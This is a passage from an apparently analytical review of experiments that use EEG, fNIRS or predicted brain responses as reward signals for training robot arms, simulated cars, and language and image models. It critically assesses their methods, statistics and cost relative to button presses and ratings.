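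Live feedback requires a person to watch for many hours. The Korea University arms trained for 150,000 time steps in one study and 250,000 in the other. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) showed people a computer game at one move every 1.5 seconds. At that pace, someone would have to watch the arms for about 63 hours in the first study and 104 in the second, for a single training run. The July 2025 decoder also needs 2 seconds of EEG for each score. A continuously moving arm makes many small movements in that time, so engineers would have to work out which ones the viewer objected to.

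### Games

Iturrate and colleagues first proposed taking a robot's reward from the EEG of a person watching it in 2010. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier systems that combined ErrPs with reinforcement learning dealt with very simple problems and used the ErrP as their only reward. Researchers also calibrated the decoder on much the same task that the agent was supposed to learn. This defeats the purpose, because calibration requires labelling moves as right or wrong, and researchers who can already do that for the task itself can reward the agent directly, without a viewer.

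Xu and colleagues therefore tried calibrating the decoder on one game and training the agent on another. They recorded EEG from five people watching three simple grid games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target. In Catch, a cart moves under a falling egg, and in Maze, a player looks for the way to a fixed goal. They measured decoders by AUC, the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct move. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The results suggest that calibrating on a simpler game can work, but that the choice of game matters. On Maze, a decoder trained on Maze itself scored 0.89, one trained on Catch scored 0.81, and one trained on Wobble scored 0.69.

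The researchers compared two ways of using the decoder. In the first, called "full access", the agent gets a decoded reaction to every move it makes during training. In the second, people watch 10 or 20 complete games before training starts, and the researchers use the decoded reactions to fit a function that estimates how good each move is. They assume that viewers tend to approve of better moves, which limits the effect of any one wrongly decoded reaction. The function then supplies extra rewards during training, so nobody has to watch. It is a reward model like the ones used in RLHF, but trained on decoded EEG instead of stated preferences.

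The weight on these extra rewards shrinks as training goes on:

β(e) = 3e^(−e/80)

In the exponent, e is the number of games the agent has played, and the other e is the mathematical constant. The weight starts at 3 and drops to about 1.1 after 80 games and about 0.15 after 240. The agent therefore gets the most help at the beginning, when it rarely reaches the goal on its own. Later, decoding errors have little influence on it. When Xu and colleagues kept the weight constant, training was less stable.

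With the learned reward, the agent trained 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback. In Maze, it needed an average of about 506 reactions per person, compared with about 2,070 with full access. At one move every 1.5 seconds, collecting 2,070 reactions would take about 52 minutes, but each participant spent less than 15 minutes on each game. The full-access runs must therefore have reused recorded reactions, unless the 15-minute limit applied only to some of the sessions.

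Xu and colleagues also tested how well people could label an agent's moves by hand. They hired online workers to watch a maze agent that moved correctly 80 per cent of the time and to label each move correct or wrong by pressing a key. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly labelled 57 per cent of the correct moves and 42 per cent of the wrong ones. After the researchers removed the quarter of the workers who had labelled fewer than half the moves, the figures rose to 74 and 53 per cent. In a separate analysis of a dozen people watching the maze, the EEG decoder correctly labelled 70 per cent of the correct moves and 73 per cent of the wrong ones. The decoder was therefore better than the remaining workers at catching errors, but no better at recognising correct moves.

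The comparison put key presses at a disadvantage. Most workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per move, and they had to press a key for every move, even though pressing only for errors would have been enough. They also worked remotely and were not the same people who wore the EEG caps. More importantly, Xu and colleagues never trained an agent on the key presses, so their study cannot show which kind of feedback teaches an agent faster.

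In the same analysis, the decoder's noise varied slightly with the type of error. The decoder detected 77 per cent of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong cell and 72 per cent of those in which the agent wrongly stayed where it was.

### Simulated robot arms

The Korea University group replayed EEG recordings from a public dataset while its simulated arm learned. The recordings came from 12 people who had seen a real robot behave unexpectedly in an earlier experiment. The group describes a person in an EEG cap watching the arm, but nobody did this in its experiments.

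*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, from July 2025, tested a decoder on each of 12 participants after training it on EEG from the other 11. The decoders were mostly 70 to 90 per cent accurate, though for some participants they did little better than guessing. In the last third of training, the robot arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the brain signal. It never succeeded with only the sparse task reward, and it succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts with a hand-designed dense reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The paper calls the brain signal's performance comparable to the dense reward's, which is generous given the 15-point gap.

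The arm also took less direct routes with the brain signal than with the dense reward. According to the paper, this was expected because people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if the route is longer. But the people whose EEG trained the arm had never seen it or its obstacles, so their recordings could not reflect any preference about its route.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis approved in December 2025, uses the same data and contains the same table of results, so it should not count as a second experiment.

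In November 2025 the group published a new experiment with a seven-joint arm, in which they varied the weight α. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* gives these averages:

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

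A moderate weight helped, but the largest weight did more harm than good. The group thinks the amplified noise made the arm overcautious, which would explain why it had few collisions and few successes at 0.5. The group also concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the paper's figures show more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal. All these averages are uncertain. At α = 0.3, for instance, the success rate is 0.37 with a reported spread of 0.45, close to the largest possible for such an average. This suggests that in each run the arm either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

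The group then used the weight of 0.3 with each of the 12 decoders, applying each one to a person it had not been trained on. For nearly all participants, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward alone, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. This result fits the noise example above and is better than the fNIRS decoders' results with new people.

The best weight differed between the two studies. In July it was 0.7, the highest of the three values tried, but in November even 0.5 was worse than no brain signal. A change in p affects both formulas equally strongly, so the difference must come from something else, such as the arm, the task or chance. Engineers would probably have to search for a good weight each time. They would need a separate measure of how well the arm does its job to compare weights, and no such measure exists for many of the goals that interest alignment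 researchers.

Neither paper explains how the software matched old recordings to the arm's new movements, which is a more basic problem. If it played them in their original order, the score was unrelated to what the arm had just done, and the gains would be hard to explain. If it played an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, some rule must already have identified the mistake, and the EEG only added realistic noise to that rule's output. In the second case, the experiments show that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoded ErrP, but not that a viewer's reactions can teach it anything its designers hadn't already written into the rule.

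### Blood oxygenation

Santaniello and colleagues trained decoders but no agent in the fNIRS study of 25 people described earlier. Decoders trained on a group and tested on other recordings from the same people had an average F1 score of 0.67 when they sorted performance into two classes and 0.46 with three, where guessing gives 0.33. The best two-class score was 0.72, for people who only watched the robot task.

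In July 2026 the group followed up with *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. The training data came from robot sessions with 21 people, some of whom had watched the robot while others steered it with a controller. Nobody watched the simulated arm as it learned from the robot's recorded moves and the fNIRS signals recorded with them. Because the moves and signals were recorded together, each brain signal here did belong to the move it was used to score.

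The team tried adding the signal in three places: the reward (as in the EEG experiments), the *Q-value*, and the priority that determines how often the algorithm revisits a stored move. The Q-value is the algorithm's running estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given situation. If the decoder classed a move as good, for example, the software multiplied the average Q-value of good moves by the decoder's confidence and added the result to the move's own Q-value. The baseline arm learned from the same recorded moves without the brain signal.

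Adding the signal to the Q-values clearly improved learning, and adding it to the priorities helped a little. Adding it to the reward, as the EEG experiments did, made little or no difference. The team thinks the Q-values work best because they influence the policy most directly. The extra reward may also have had less room to help because the baseline agent already used hindsight experience replay. With this technique, the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the cube ended up as the goal, so it handled sparse rewards better than an ordinary agent would.

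To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, the team added noise to the decoder's output. As the noise increased, the arm that used the signal in its Q-values fell back towards the baseline, while the arm that used it in its reward, which had gained nothing, hardly changed. This is good evidence that the decoder's output carried useful information. The recorded data helped most at the very start of training, and the brain signal no longer improved learning once the arm succeeded in more than a fifth of its attempts.

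It is less clear whether the arm learned from the viewers' judgments or from the near-optimal policies that again supplied the decoder's labels. Those policies could already perform the task, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what the viewers thought. The team also trained the decoders on all the available participants, so the experiment does not test whether the method works on someone new, as the group's earlier decoders had failed to do.

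### Driving with predicted brain responses

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on predicted brain responses. They first recorded EEG from people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. They kept 20 of 32 recruits, excluding those who had motion sickness or were not engaged enough in the driving. In one scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning. Their EEG showed a positive wave 300 to 500 milliseconds later, and it was larger when they had to brake themselves than when software worked the pedals.

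This wave belongs to the P300 family, not the ErrPs, and reflects surprise and mental effort. The car ahead had braked suddenly, but the participant's own car had done nothing wrong. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether the wave would be strong. It was right 82 per cent of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time.

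A new simulated car then learned to drive without any person or EEG involved. At each step, the software subtracted the predicted probability of a strong wave from the reward, in effect penalising the car for getting into situations that would have startled or strained a human driver. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still, and earned a reward for keeping a suitable distance.

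This is the only one of these studies to have trained agents on both neural and behavioural feedback for the same task. For the behavioural version, three people watched pairs of two-second driving clips and stated which they preferred, 2,000 times in all, which took about ten hours. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the answers. They scored each car out of 100 for how much of its route it completed, with a deduction for collisions:

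| Feedback | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Stated preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Cars trained with the brain-based reward did best in both scenarios, but the researchers trained only five cars per method. If the spreads are standard deviations across those five, the lead over stated preferences is 13 points with a standard error of about 22 in the braking scenario, and 8 points with a standard error of about 13 in the left turn, so either lead could easily be chance. The 63-point improvement over no human feedback in the braking scenario, with a standard error of about 16, is much more convincing.

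Even that improvement may depend little on the brain signals. The network learned to recognise scenes in which the car ahead brakes hard. A network trained to predict hard braking without EEG might have worked as well, but Zhuang and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. They also note that their network works only for the scenarios it was trained on, so a new kind of hazard would require new recordings.

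### Live viewers and behavioural comparisons

| Experiment | Person watching while the agent trained | Source of the brain-based signal | Behavioural feedback on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, full access | Intended, but probably not throughout | Decoded EEG | Key presses, for labelling accuracy only |
| Xu and colleagues, learned reward | No | Model trained on decoded EEG | Key presses, for labelling accuracy only |
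| Korea University, July and December 2025 | No | Replayed EEG | No |
| Korea University, November 2025 | No | Replayed EEG | No |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 25 people | No agent trained | None | No |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 21 people | No | Recorded fNIRS | No |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No | Model that predicts the EEG response | Stated preferences |

No agent in these experiments learned from a person who was reacting to it at the time, except possibly in the full-access runs. A recording made beforehand cannot reflect how people's reactions change as they watch. For example, they may get bored or get used to a repeated mistake.

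None of the experiments trained one agent on brain signals and another on button presses, although a button is the cheapest alternative and the most important one for neural feedback to outperform. A fair test would have the same people watch the same kind of agent twice, once wearing an EEG cap and once pressing a key whenever something looked wrong. It would allow both methods the same amount of the viewers' time, including time spent fitting the cap and calibrating the decoder, and then compare how well the two agents did the task.

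## Can brain signals align language and image models?

A robot can learn from a person's reaction to a single move, but a language model produces whole answers, which a person has to read before their brain can respond to the content. Donoso gives a formula for adding a neural signal to RLHF anyway, and since late 2025 a few small experiments have tried EEG with language and image models.

### Donoso's training objective

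Ordinary RLHF adjusts a language model so that a reward model scores its answers highly, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself. Donoso adds one term, αB:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Training tries to make J as large as possible by changing θ, the model's adjustable parameters. Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The other symbols are:

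- r(x, y), the score from a reward model trained on people's stated preferences
- B(x, y), a number derived from value-related brain activity, for example in the ventral striatum or the vmPFC, with α setting how much it counts
- π_θ(y|x), the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x
- π_ref(y|x), the same probability for a fixed *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training
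- β, which sets how heavily the model pays for departing from the reference model

The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the reference model keeps optimisation from moving too far from a model that already wrote plausible language. The penalty therefore also limits how much a faulty reward can change the model.

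Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem. The reward model gives a blunt answer 2.0 and a gentler one 1.8, and their neural values are −0.5 and 0.4. With α at 0.5, the totals are 1.75 and 2.0, so the gentler answer scores higher. If the model in training has become four times as likely as the reference model to give that answer, the penalty with β at 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The gentler answer's total falls to 1.86, which is still higher unless the blunt answer has become much less likely than under the reference model. Whether the gentler answer is better depends on what the neural value measures, since people may enjoy gentle comments more but learn less from them.

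Donoso's paper is theoretical and does not try to show that any particular algorithm works. He assumes that someone has already processed and normalised the brain signal into a meaningful number. This is a large assumption, because it requires solving the problems of reliability and reverse inference described earlier.

He also suggests uses other than the formula. Signs of confidence in an annotator's brain activity could determine how much weight their rating gets, and signs of surprise could flag answers for closer review. An eye tracker could link brain responses to the passage the annotator was reading, so the reward applied to one paragraph instead of the whole answer. Weighting ratings by confidence relies less on the neural signal than the formula does, because the rating still determines which answer is better.

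### Predicting the brain's response

Donoso allows B to be measured or predicted by a model trained on recordings. For most of the training, B would have to be predicted. If a training run produces 100,000 answers and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all in a scanner would take about 830 hours. Nobody could record the responses in advance, because the model's answers change as it learns. RLHF deals with the same problem by using a reward model in place of a human rater.

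A model that predicts B is therefore a second reward model, trained on brain recordings instead of ratings. If it is wrong about an unusual answer, no recording will correct it unless the researchers collect more.

Donoso suggests starting with existing prediction models, citing TRIBE v2 as a recent example. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced the model in March 2026 as a "digital twin" of human neural activity, and Meta released both the model and its code. TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language, so it could in principle predict a brain response to any answer a chatbot writes.

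TRIBE v2 has several limitations as a source of reward. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) explains that the model predicts a population-level response by default, so it would not provide the individually tailored reward that AE Studio had hoped for. In that paper, it also predicts activity only on the cortical surface, which excludes the ventral striatum. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), which presents the model, acknowledges that it treats the brain as a passive observer and not as something that produces behaviour, whereas a person judging an answer does more than observe it. Donoso himself warns that the training data of such models may not cover the signals he wants, and expects that researchers will eventually need to make recordings for this purpose.

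### Direct preference optimization

The first experiment to train a language model on preferences decoded from EEG predated Donoso's formula and used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

The two methods are closely related. If training balances a reward r against the KL penalty, the best possible policy π* has a known form:

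π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer can thus be read off from how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the same prompt. RLHF commonly assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant cancels in the subtraction, so DPO can adjust the model directly to minimise

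−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ] )

The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and the model doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

DPO uses only which answer in each pair was preferred, so the model learns the same thing whether a decoder scores one answer far above the other or barely above it. Brain signals vary continuously, which Donoso considers an advantage over discrete ratings, but using them this way discards the size of the difference between scores.

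### Training on the EEG of people reading film reviews

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) uses brain data from an existing collection in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews. EEG and eye movements were recorded together, so Harada and Oseki could match each word to the EEG from when the reader was looking at it. The readers saw the sentences one at a time and tried to infer whether each was positive, negative or neutral, but never compared two texts.

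Harada and Oseki made the comparisons afterwards from the sentiment labels. They paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and always marked the positive sentence as preferred, so the comparisons do not show what any reader liked. Someone who enjoyed a scathing film review would still count as preferring the bland praise it was paired with.

For the decoder, they adapted Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, to output a score instead of the next word. Its input was the text of the sentence together with the EEG for each word. They trained it on nine-tenths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every sentence had been in the test set. Each test set had about 14 positive sentences and 26 others, which makes 364 pairs, or 3,640 over the ten rounds. The decoder had to give the positive sentence the higher score:

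| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

With Llama-3-8B, adding EEG removed about a sixth of the errors. Adding noise instead made the decoder worse, which helps rule out that any extra input would have had the same effect. It also means the gain from EEG is the 3.6 points over text alone, not the 7.5 points over noise.

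The EEG's contribution is less clear. The readers were trying to work out the sentiment, so their brain activity may reflect their conclusion about the sentence rather than whether they liked it. The signal may also contain traces of eye movements, since these determined which stretch of EEG went with which word. *Cognitive Feedback* cites earlier work that used eye tracking to tune language models. A decoder given text and eye movements but no EEG would have been a useful comparison, and the same collection included the eye-movement recordings.

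Every sentiment label also came from people who had read the same sentences, so the text already contained the information needed to predict the labels. EEG helped a decoder trained on a few hundred sentences extract that information. A decoder trained on more text might have performed as well without EEG.

Harada and Oseki then trained GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews by using DPO on the decoder's choices. They tested it with a short prompt like the one used in training and with the first ten words of 100 neutral or negative sentences. GPT-4o, a much larger model, judged which of two outputs was more positive, and a sentiment classifier provided a second check.

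The trained model wrote more positive text than the original GPT-2-large, and the effect grew with the number of training pairs. The original's text was already positive more than 70 per cent of the time on the training prompt, so the change was clearest with negative openings. Given the start of a complaint about a 77-minute film, the trained model answered its rhetorical question with "Absolutely!" and then praised the players of a great team. The model had learned to write the positive text that the labels rewarded, but that did not make this a better film review.

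To compare EEG with ordinary feedback, the researchers used sentences that people had also rated for sentiment on a five-level scale. They paired each of the 22 positive sentences with each of the 23 others, which gave 506 pairs. GPT-2-large did about as well with EEG-based feedback as with the human ratings, or slightly better. The same was true when they compared EEG-based feedback with "AI feedback", the choices of the decoder that saw only text.

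This comparison was very unlikely to find a difference, because if the decoders were as accurate on these pairs as on the full set, the decoder with EEG labelled only about 18 more of the 506 pairs correctly than the decoder without it. The AI feedback was also weaker than it needed to be. Harada and Oseki relied on GPT-4o to judge which review was more positive when they evaluated the results, so they could also have used it to label the training pairs, without any recordings.

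They showed that labels produced partly from EEG are good enough to steer a small language model towards an easily recognised quality. They acknowledge that the method may not carry over to open-ended tasks or larger models.

### Rewriting image prompts when the viewer seems dissatisfied

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded people's brain responses to images they were judging. The system is meant for people who cannot easily speak or type, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, but the ten participants were healthy. Each completed 130 trials, in which they read a prompt, saw an image made from it, and pressed a button to rate it "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". Many prompts were difficult, such as one that asked for exactly seven ice cubes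 and three coins.

The participants then immediately rated each image again, and the researchers excluded trials in which the two ratings disagreed. They also balanced the two classes, using at most 50 trials of each per person. The best decoder classified satisfaction correctly in 80.7 per cent of the remaining trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is a clear result for EEG, but it applies to images that people rated consistently. In ordinary use the decoder would also have to classify images people were unsure about, which Zhang and colleagues excluded because they expected them to lack a distinct error signal.

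The decoder used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the electrodes over the movement areas of the brain made the least difference. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder was not just detecting preparation to press the button, but it could still have been detecting facial muscle activity or eye movements. The frontal electrodes, which mattered most, are close to the eyes and forehead, and the best decoder kept frequencies up to 75 hertz, where muscle activity is strong. The method also relies on the button press to choose which two seconds to decode, so it would lack that marker for someone who cannot press a button.

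In the complete system, an image model makes a picture, the person looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the picture. If it is lower, a second AI model compares the picture with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the image model tries again, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether to try again. It does not indicate what was wrong with the picture, and it never changes either model's parameters, so the next user starts with the same system.

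Zhang and colleagues tested seven image models, and five people rated the results. All seven models did better at the end of the process than on their first attempt. The table shows four of the models, and the calculation in its last column is explained below.

| Image model | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image | Calculated, if rewriting had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
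| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 84% |

The improvement could have come from the second AI model, which saw the request and the picture and could correct a miscounted coin without knowing what the viewer thought. It could also have come from selection, because a system that keeps trying until the viewer seems satisfied will do better even if the new prompts are no improvement. The last column estimates the effect of selection alone, assuming that every new image was as likely to satisfy the viewer as the first and that the decoder was right 80 per cent of the time about both satisfied and dissatisfied viewers.

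On these assumptions, selection could account for most of the gain with GPT-4o Image but only a small part with Stable Diffusion XL, where the rewritten prompts must have mattered more. The experiment cannot separate the effects of selection and rewriting, because Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. They did not test a system that always rewrote the prompt, or one that rewrote it just as often but at random. They argue that the steady rise in scores over five rounds shows that EEG guided the system, but repeated rewriting could produce the same rise without EEG.

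Two other triggers would also have been easy to test. One is the participants' own button presses, the obvious alternative for anyone able to make them. The other is an automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt. The researchers computed such a score anyway, and it rose for all seven models. If that score could have triggered the rewrites equally well, the system would not have needed a brain signal even for people who cannot move.

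The success rates are in some doubt. In an appendix, the strongest commercial models have success rates of only about 70 to 75 per cent on the difficult prompts, but in the main results their rates are above 90 per cent after rewriting and at most 65 per cent before it. Donoso cites this study as a successful use of EEG to align a model's outputs with human preferences. The study shows that a decoder can recognise satisfaction fairly well, but it does not test his objective, since nothing in the system learns from the signal.

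### Adding EEG to existing reward models

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closer to testing Donoso's idea. Twenty-one people compared pairs of responses from vision-language models (language models that also accept images) while researchers recorded their EEG. Unlike the film-review readers, these participants made the kind of judgement that RLHF uses.

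The EEG contained some information about which response was preferred, and it matched human preference labels more closely than AI-generated labels. When combined with conventionally trained reward models, real EEG consistently did better than noise, but the combination did not beat the reward models alone.

Harada and Oseki did improve on text alone. The baseline may explain the difference, since their text decoder had learned from a few hundred sentences, while a pretrained reward model has usually learned from far more comparisons, which leaves less for EEG to add. In Donoso's formula, an α of zero would work just as well for a signal that adds nothing to the reward model's score. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* describes its combination as exploratory, so a better way of combining EEG with the reward model's score might still help.

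### No current large model trained on a brain-based reward

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a current large language or image model on a reward decoded from brain activity. Harada and Oseki came closest, but they used GPT-2-large, a model from 2019. Donoso also cites studies that fine-tuned language and audio models on brain recordings, in some cases from only six or eight people. Those studies brought the models' internal representations closer to brain activity but did not reward outputs that people preferred.

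One obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports using more than 200,000 preference pairs for DPO. The film-review experiment had 3,640 pairs made from 400 sentences. Each trial in the image experiment took about 28 seconds, so 200,000 judgements at that pace would require roughly 1,560 hours of EEG. A decoder that generalised well would need fewer recordings, but nobody has established how many. Donoso writes that existing results are too limited to show how performance would grow with more brain data.

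Once existing models and data are no longer enough, he suggests adding EEG headsets to RLHF sessions that are already planned. He expects this to add little to the cost of a session. It would also produce ratings and brain recordings for the same answers, so researchers could train one model on the ratings alone and another on both.

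## Do brain signals add information that choices and ratings lack?

Ratings are already evidence of a person's intent, so brain recordings help only if they add to that evidence. Donoso's proposed comparison of models trained with and without brain recordings would do much to show whether they do, provided the researchers scored both models on something besides more ratings.

Information theory has a measure for this, called *conditional mutual information*:

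I(intent; brain | behaviour) = H(intent | behaviour) − H(intent | behaviour, brain)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit, and a question with a known answer has an entropy of zero. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains about what a person wants after seeing their behavior. The second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the brain recording. If the two are equal, the recording adds no information about what the person wants.

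A decoder can predict a person's choices less accurately than another and still add more information about what the person wants. Suppose a person wants one of two answers, each equally likely, and presses the button for the one they want 90 per cent of the time. An observer who sees the press still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which one that is. One decoder predicts the press correctly 81 per cent of the time, but its errors are unrelated to what the person wants, so it adds zero bits. A second decoder matches the person's intent 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's pressing errors. It agrees with the press in only 66 per cent of cases, but it adds about 0.04 bits.

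Even the useful decoder should not overrule the person, because when the two disagree, the person's button press is still right 79 per cent of the time. But those disagreements make up 34 per cent of cases and include 70 per cent of the wrong presses, so the system could ask the person to recheck just those answers.

### What a decoder knows about a button press

Zhang and colleagues' decoder, described in the previous section, matched people's ratings of images 80.7 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied ratings, and assuming the decoder was equally accurate on both, the information it carried about a rating is

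1 + 0.807 log₂ 0.807 + 0.193 log₂ 0.193 = 1 − 0.250 − 0.458 ≈ 0.29 bits

The button press already records the full one-bit rating, so even a perfect decoder would only recover from brain signals what the researchers already had. High accuracy at reproducing ratings therefore cannot show that a brain signal adds anything to them.

There is an exception. People press the wrong button by accident, or rate the same picture differently when tired, and a decoder trained on many such ratings may average out the slips. It could then be closer to the person's settled view than any single rating. If the decoder's errors and the person's slips are independent, the rate at which the two agree is

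a = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

where q is the share of ratings that match the settled view and p is the share of decoder outputs that match it. An agreement of 80.7 per cent fits several combinations:

| Ratings that match the settled view | Decoder outputs that match it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 95% | 84% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 85% | 94% |
| 81% | Nearly 100% |

If fewer than about 89 per cent of ratings match the settled view, the decoder is a better guide to that view than the ratings are. That is unlikely for Zhang and colleagues, who kept only trials in which people gave the same rating twice. If people make independent mistakes in 10 per cent of their ratings, only about 1 per cent of the ratings kept are wrong, which leaves little noise to average out.

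A decoder is one of several ways to correct a person's slips. Asking the person three times and taking the majority answer would raise 90 per cent accuracy to 97 per cent, if the slips were independent. An ordinary reward model also averages over noisy ratings, which may partly explain why the EEG in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* did not improve on conventional reward models. None of these methods removes an error that the person makes every time, such as believing a confident but false answer.

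A fair test therefore needs an outcome that neither signal was trained on. For example, people could judge a chatbot's advice while wearing an EEG cap, then learn whether the advice was correct and give a considered verdict a day later. The researchers would try to predict that verdict from the advice and the original behaviour, first without the EEG and then with it. Both predictors would have to work on new people and new advice. No published experiment on neural feedback appears to have done this.

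### When is brain data worth its cost?

Donoso takes a practical criterion from *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues. Under this criterion, brain data is worth collecting if it costs less than behavioural data or contains information that behaviour cannot reveal. The costs are best compared in bits of information per dollar, since a cheap recording may contain very little.

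Behaviour can convey information faster than brain-computer interfaces have so far. Speech conveys an estimated 39 bits a second. The best reported rates for brain-computer interfaces are about 13 bits a second for decoding speech from implanted electrodes, 7 for decoding text from fMRI, 1.3 for free spelling with ordinary EEG and 0.08 for fNIRS. Some EEG systems reach 17 by having the user look at flickering symbols, but they detect only where the user is looking and can't tell what the user thinks of what they see.

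All these figures are for people who are trying to communicate. A decoder that reads reactions is much slower. The image experiment yielded 0.29 bits about the ratings per 28-second trial, or about 0.01 bits per second.

If researchers add brain recording to a rating session they had already planned, as Donoso suggests, they need to weigh only its extra cost against the extra information it provides. In the two-answer example, the button press gives 0.53 bits about intent and the useful decoder adds 0.04, an increase of about 8 per cent. If the headset, its fitting and the calibration added 10 per cent to the cost of the session, the money would be slightly better spent on more ratings.

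Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, work out a related trade-off mathematically. They consider a model that learns a task from n_T labelled examples and n_B brain recordings, made while people responded to the same kind of input. They define an exchange rate ρ by

ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρn_B)

where ε is the model's error on new examples. If ρ is 3, each recording is worth three labels. If it is 0.1, ten recordings are worth one label.

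In their model, brain recordings help mainly by indicating what to ignore. The recorded activity responds to some features of the input and not to others. If the features it ignores are also irrelevant to the task, the learner can give them less weight and needs fewer labels. But brain and task never match perfectly, so the benefit has a ceiling. With unlimited recordings and many labels, the recordings are together worth at most

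v = σ²(d − k)² / (dm²)

labels. Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of dimensions to which the recorded activity responds, and m measures how much of the task depends on features the recording misses. With σ² = 1, d = 100, k = 10 and m = 0.3, the ceiling is 900 labels. That would halve the labels needed by a project that would otherwise use 1,800. A project with 100,000 labels would save less than 1 per cent.

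The theory also gives a condition for collecting new recordings when the budget is large:

F = (c_T / c_B) × ((d − k) / d) × (σ² / δ) > 1

c_T and c_B are the costs of a label and a recording, and δ reflects how hard it is to learn the useful features from the brain data. If a recording costs 20 times as much as a label and k is a tenth of d, then σ²/δ must be above 22. In one of the paper's simulations, which deliberately used conditions favourable to brain data, a cost ratio of 20 was too high for any recordings to be worthwhile. If a scanner costs $500 an hour, a labeller costs $15 an hour, and both produce samples at the same rate, the cost ratio is 33.

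Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow conditions and in small amounts. They also find that recordings unrelated to the task can slightly improve learning, because fitting them constrains the model much as adding noise does. If a model trained with brain data beats one trained without it, that is therefore weak evidence that the brain data was informative.

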